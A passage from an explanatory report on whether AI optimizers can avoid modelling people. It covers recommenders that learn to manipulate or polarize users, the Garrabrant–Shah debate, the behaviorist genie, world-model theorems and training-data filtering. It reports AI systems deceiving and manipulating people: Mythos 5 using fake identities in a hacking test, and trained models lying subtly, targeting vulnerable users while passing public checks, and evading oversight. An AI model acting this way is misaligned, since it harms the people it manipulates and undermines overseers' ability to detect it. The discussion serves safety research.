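It is also unclear how much more persuasive a model becomes by knowing the individual it is talking to. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Another, by Hackenburg and others, found only small effects from personalization and much larger ones from filling a message with facts.

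*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misaligned behavior that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors models that learn what each user wants, but acknowledges that they could also learn a user's emotional weak points and gradually shift the user's wishes in a profitable direction. In the UK hacking test, Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to manipulate a real person.

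### Manipulation without a human model

A system can learn to manipulate people without modelling them if its reward depends on how they react. Suppose the fan controller loses points for complaints. Occupants complain if it cuts the fresh air all at once, but if it happens to cut the air slightly each day, they come to think of stale air as normal and don't complain. The gradual cut scores better, so the controller keeps doing it.

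*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how learning systems come to change the people they are supposed to serve. A program that predicts which articles readers will click can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable. Designers may expect to prevent the second by rewarding the program only for its present accuracy, so that it gains nothing from changing its future readers.

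The researchers tested this expectation with a simple game that involves no people. A learner's reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Learners that had been cooperating were more likely to have good scores at selection, so the training copied them without any learner having to predict this.

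Even without population-based training, a Q-learner that counted only the present reward cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the better row of the table.

In a simulated news service, showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. The recommender was a one-layer neural network. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also changed its readers' interests faster and further. The network did predict clicks, which is a crude human model, but it had no part that predicted how an article would change a reader. (The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so their finding is only that the training method increased it.)

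They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made itself. This largely fixed the problem in the game but didn't work well for the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a strategy that looked more deliberate in an ordinary Q-learner. The learner recommended 30 political articles to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each article, and received rewards for clicks. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side. The learner's only input was a record of past clicks, and it had no explicit model of anyone's opinions.

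The learner spent most of the first quarter of each session with left-wing users finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and later collected more clicks on left-wing ones. It exploited polarization with every type of user except centrists.

A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article makes the user 10% more likely to click left-wing ones, up to the simulation's limit of 75%, the user reaches that limit after seven right-wing articles. Showing 23 left-wing articles after that brings the session's total to about 18 clicks.

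The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to manipulate by trial and error, but not how often real recommenders do. Kasirzadeh and Evans greatly simplified polarization, and they chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy in a small problem. A recommender with millions of articles might never find its best policy.

One proposed remedy requires a better model of the user. Designers would first model a user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if the user became interested in politics on her own, an outdated model would keep her from getting more political articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this problem unsolved.

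### What a human model adds

A human model makes it easier to target the right people. The Q-learner had to show users several articles to find out what they liked, while the language model trained by Williams and colleagues could recognize a vulnerable user from a short description before replying. This matters most when few people are vulnerable. In the example with invented ratings, a learner that couldn't recognize the vulnerable 2% would have given them good advice.

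A model of people also makes the search much faster. If a message has ten sentences and each could take 20 forms, there are about ten trillion possible messages. A learner without one could try only a tiny fraction of them, but a language model can start with the kinds of messages that have persuaded people before.

Modelling people may also help a system hide what it is doing, though the evidence for this is weaker. A system that can predict an inspector might get past a check the first time, while a system that doesn't model people can learn to get past it only through repeated encounters. The experiments by Williams and colleagues don't show such foresight. Their booking assistant became subtler because the filter removed its cruder lies from training, and trial and error alone could produce that result. The targeted model passed the public tests because it behaved normally with users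 who weren't gameable.

A human model doesn't supply the incentive to manipulate people. A program that predicts asthma attacks from hospital records contains information about people, but if its reward depends only on accurate predictions about past patients, changing what anyone believes doesn't increase that reward. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by excluding people's reactions from the reward, even if they keep the human model. This protection is incomplete because a person can still get in the way of a task that isn't about people. The software maintainer, for example, was relevant to Mythos 5's task only because he or she could reject its code.

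### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

In a 2019 reply to the essay, Rohin Shah argued that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. He measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of behaviors still under consideration. Choosing one transit plan out of a million takes about 20 bits, but a general instruction to avoid large side effects supplies only a few. A system with enough information to be very useful would understand people well enough to model them. Shah therefore thought that avoiding human models would help only in unusual circumstances, such as when one developer is far ahead of all the others or global coordination is very strong, because otherwise somebody would build the more useful system.

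Kumar and Garrabrant had already acknowledged much of this. They wrote that even if a system could prove difficult theorems or build things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how people would use it to make the future go well. In a February 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant said he thought there was only a small probability that systems without human models could be enough to get humanity through the dangers of advanced AI. He still thought the chance justified research, because he wasn't satisfied with any of the other plans. A system without human models might, for instance, help scientists invent better brain scanning.

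Shah agreed that some scientific systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need no model of people. He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply its training feedback. A system that people train to do physics can get by with a fairly limited model of them, while one that sells things has to model its customers however its developers train it.

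Garrabrant replied that the training methods Shah favored have people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers. The correct answer to a physics problem doesn't depend on who checks it, but the system can learn something about a reviewer from their opinion of its reasoning. Shah accepted this and, using a number he said he had made up, guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a marketing system.

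This was a real concession, and Shah said that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He still preferred to have people judge the reasoning, because a system that learns from results alone may reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a risk, but a different kind of risk, and he wasn't sure which was worse. (Shah also doubted that a much more capable system would stay ignorant of people.)

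Much of their disagreement is about how well people can oversee a system that models them. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a system manipulating people from one honestly trying to help them. Shah was more optimistic, partly because researchers can look for signs of deception inside a system and test what it would do in other situations.

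The experiments by Williams and colleagues give each of them some support. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, so a reader who trusted the reasoning could have mistaken manipulation for help. But another language model that read the replies could usually detect the harmful ones about dangerous urges and politics. It was much less reliable when the trained model steered users away from a booking or left out the risks of a bad decision. This kind of oversight has so far worked best on crude manipulation, and an optimizer that modelled people better would probably manipulate them more subtly.

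## Whether a capable optimizer can stay ignorant of people

If Shah was right to doubt that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people, designers can rely on that ignorance only at an early stage. How long the ignorance lasts depends on the system's task and what it learns from.

### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI designed to stay ignorant of people. A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie may learn as much as it can about materials and machines, but it may model minds only in ways that its designers have approved. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied people's behavior without discussing their thoughts. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that such a system might still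 invent and deploy nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers, simulating people who might suffer, and modelling hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. At the same time, he hoped to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about the first two problems.

In one version of the design, the AI is allowed to rewrite itself but has an internal check. When a modelling problem starts to turn into a model of a mind, the check diverts the problem to the approved class of models. In the other version, the AI has a fixed, known algorithm, and people approve each new subject before the AI models it.

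The check would have to catch every attempt to model a person, including models of "something else that was partially affected by humans". Office CO2 levels, road traffic and the price of copper all fit that description. A check that blocked all of these would make the AI useless in most workplaces, so the designers would have to decide how much information about people to allow. Having humans approve each new subject would also be difficult. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that tries to open a new subject involving people once a second. If each request took 30 seconds to review, that would be 720 hours of work a day, or eight-hour shifts for 90 people.

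In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the idea was too unlikely to matter while there was more urgent work to do. Developers would have to give up much usefulness for safety, which he thought would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that ignorance would make an AI much easier to control. He argued that if control fails as soon as the AI starts thinking about people, that is "a super scary bug", and the underlying problem will probably cause trouble anyway.

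His point about usefulness is strong for general-purpose AI, and Shah later made a similar one. The argument about the bug is less convincing. Engineers can test a bridge design by applying loads to a model of the bridge, but they have no comparable test for whether a persuasive message is honest. So their oversight could catch bad bridge designs but miss dishonest messages, even if the AI had no bug.

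### A theorem about capable agents

Whether anyone could build a behaviorist genie depends partly on how much a skilled agent has to know. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. The theorem makes these assumptions:

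- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- Each goal is a sequence of at most *n* sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

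Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. The estimate of P is then within 0.07 of the true value. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is within about 0.02. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals would still give an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge to succeed as often as it does.

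The outsider gets the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot works in a building where a sticking door opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to push the door ten times and win one of two bets. It can bet that the door will open at most *r* times, which it does by turning left first, or more than *r* times, by turning right first. The outsider repeats this with different values of *r*:

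| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A robot that always chooses the better bet switches from right to left at *r* = 3. It does this only if the door's true probability is between about 26% and 35%, so the outsider has learned that range without touching the door or looking inside the robot. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error bound includes δ.

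Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing, although its choices then give a less accurate estimate of the environment. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

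Agents with very short goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal ends after one step, even an optimal agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A fan controller designed to minimize only its next meter reading could work with just a record of which setting gives the lowest reading.

### What the theorem leaves out about people

A capable agent does not necessarily have a model of people. The outsider learned about the door by giving the robot goals that involved the door. If no goal depends on who is behind the door, the robot can be excellent at moving crates, calling elevators and opening doors without any information about the employee in the archive room. If the door sticks because people lean on it, the robot's model has to include the 30% figure but not the reason for it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise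 notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events. Suppose that opening the door injures somebody one time in a thousand, and that the robot does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. The error bound is then about 0.005, nearly five times the true risk, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can tell this risk from zero. To guarantee an estimate within 0.0005 of the true risk, the robot would have to perform this well on goals with almost 9,000 sub-goals.

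More basically, the theorem assumes there are no traps. If the state records whether a worker is alive, some states are unreachable after a death, and the proof no longer applies. The procedure also requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat the action many times, which is impossible if the action kills someone. An agent that had to reach its goals without killing anyone would presumably need to know what kills people, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

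Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In replays of the UK hacking test, Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between what it could say about the harm and what it did.

### Agents that learned about their partners

An agent comes to model people when its success depends on them, and its designers may not notice. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two players make soup together. The agent's partners were computer programs, some quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. The agent had a memory but no built-in model of its partner, and it learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

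After training, the agent usually gave new partners the job they were faster at. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, these did no better than classifiers trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered within the same game.

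The classifiers did much worse on agents that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. Those agents' memories held even less about a partner's speed than those of agents trained with only one partner. This fits the idea that an optimizer learns about others mainly when the knowledge helps it. But the agents without control still learned something, so the effect is a matter of degree.

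In another experiment, the agents couldn't see their partners and observed only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. Agents trained with varied partners still delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents had formed models of their partners, though the soup counts show only that they adapted. Either way, removing the sensors that detect people may not keep an optimizer from learning about them. A fan controller that loses points for complaints could learn which hours have the most sensitive occupants without observing any of them.

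An optimizer can also learn about people from its training data. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The *Overcooked* agents trained in such a world and still learned about their partners, so what an AI learns there depends on who else is in it. A system that people grade can also learn what its graders like.

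### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can try to keep a language model ignorant of a subject by removing it from the training text. The best-developed attempts concern dangerous biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier so that harmless ones could be kept.

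The filtered models scored at chance on one type of test of this knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The ignorance was also fairly durable when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the relevant science. It lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted.

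But the filter limited only what the models had memorized. When the researchers gave a model a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the model could usually find the answer and use it. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter had removed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for keeping capable systems ignorant. The filtered models scored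 around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while performance fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

The filtered models still wrote about medicine, and one wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model as ignorant of people as these were of medicine might be just as wrong about what hurts people if it had to act around them.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the models filtered token by token refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary requests. They were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A system that knew little about people might similarly recognize that a task involved them and ask for help, if its inputs showed some sign of them.

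### Why people are harder to filter out

Filtering training data seems to work for weapons biology but not for toxic language. In earlier studies, models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the unwanted knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that don't depend on precise facts.

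Nobody in these studies tried to remove knowledge of people, but that knowledge looks much more like the second case. A blocklist for people would have to include words such as "she", "wants" and "afraid", and most documents contain at least two such words, so the filter would leave very little to train on. The remaining text would still contain information about people, because even a repair manual that never mentions a person is written for a reader who has two hands and might forget a step.

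Even a little text about people left in the training data could teach a model about them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Knowledge of people would also be cheap to restore. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good training material to slow down anyone trying to restore weapons knowledge, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Material about people is easier to find, and anyone who wanted to teach a model about them could start with old novels.

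### AlphaFold and general language models

AlphaFold, the protein program that Shah mentioned, shows how little a useful scientific system may need to know about people. It learned from protein sequences and from structures measured in laboratories. Its training compared its predictions with those measurements, so learning what would please a reviewer would not have improved its results. The data do reflect researchers' choices about which proteins to study, but that information falls far short of a model of what people want or suffer.

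A general language model learns from text that people wrote, gets feedback from people or from programs that imitate their judgments, and does tasks that depend on what a user meant. It would be very hard to keep such a system ignorant of people by removing only one of these sources, because the others would remain.

AlphaFold can probably stay ignorant of people as long as its task stays the same, since training it to predict proteins more accurately would not obviously teach it about people. However, AlphaFold only makes predictions, so it is a poor guide to optimizers that act on the world. A controller for a sealed machine is a closer comparison. It could also stay ignorant of people, but if its owner puts it in charge of an occupied building and rewards it for avoiding complaints, learning about the occupants will help it earn that reward.

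Developers can also give a language-model agent a protein predictor to use as a tool. The predictor gains no knowledge of people, but the combined system has all of the agent's. Many users will want this combination because a protein predictor can't infer which disease they are trying to treat.
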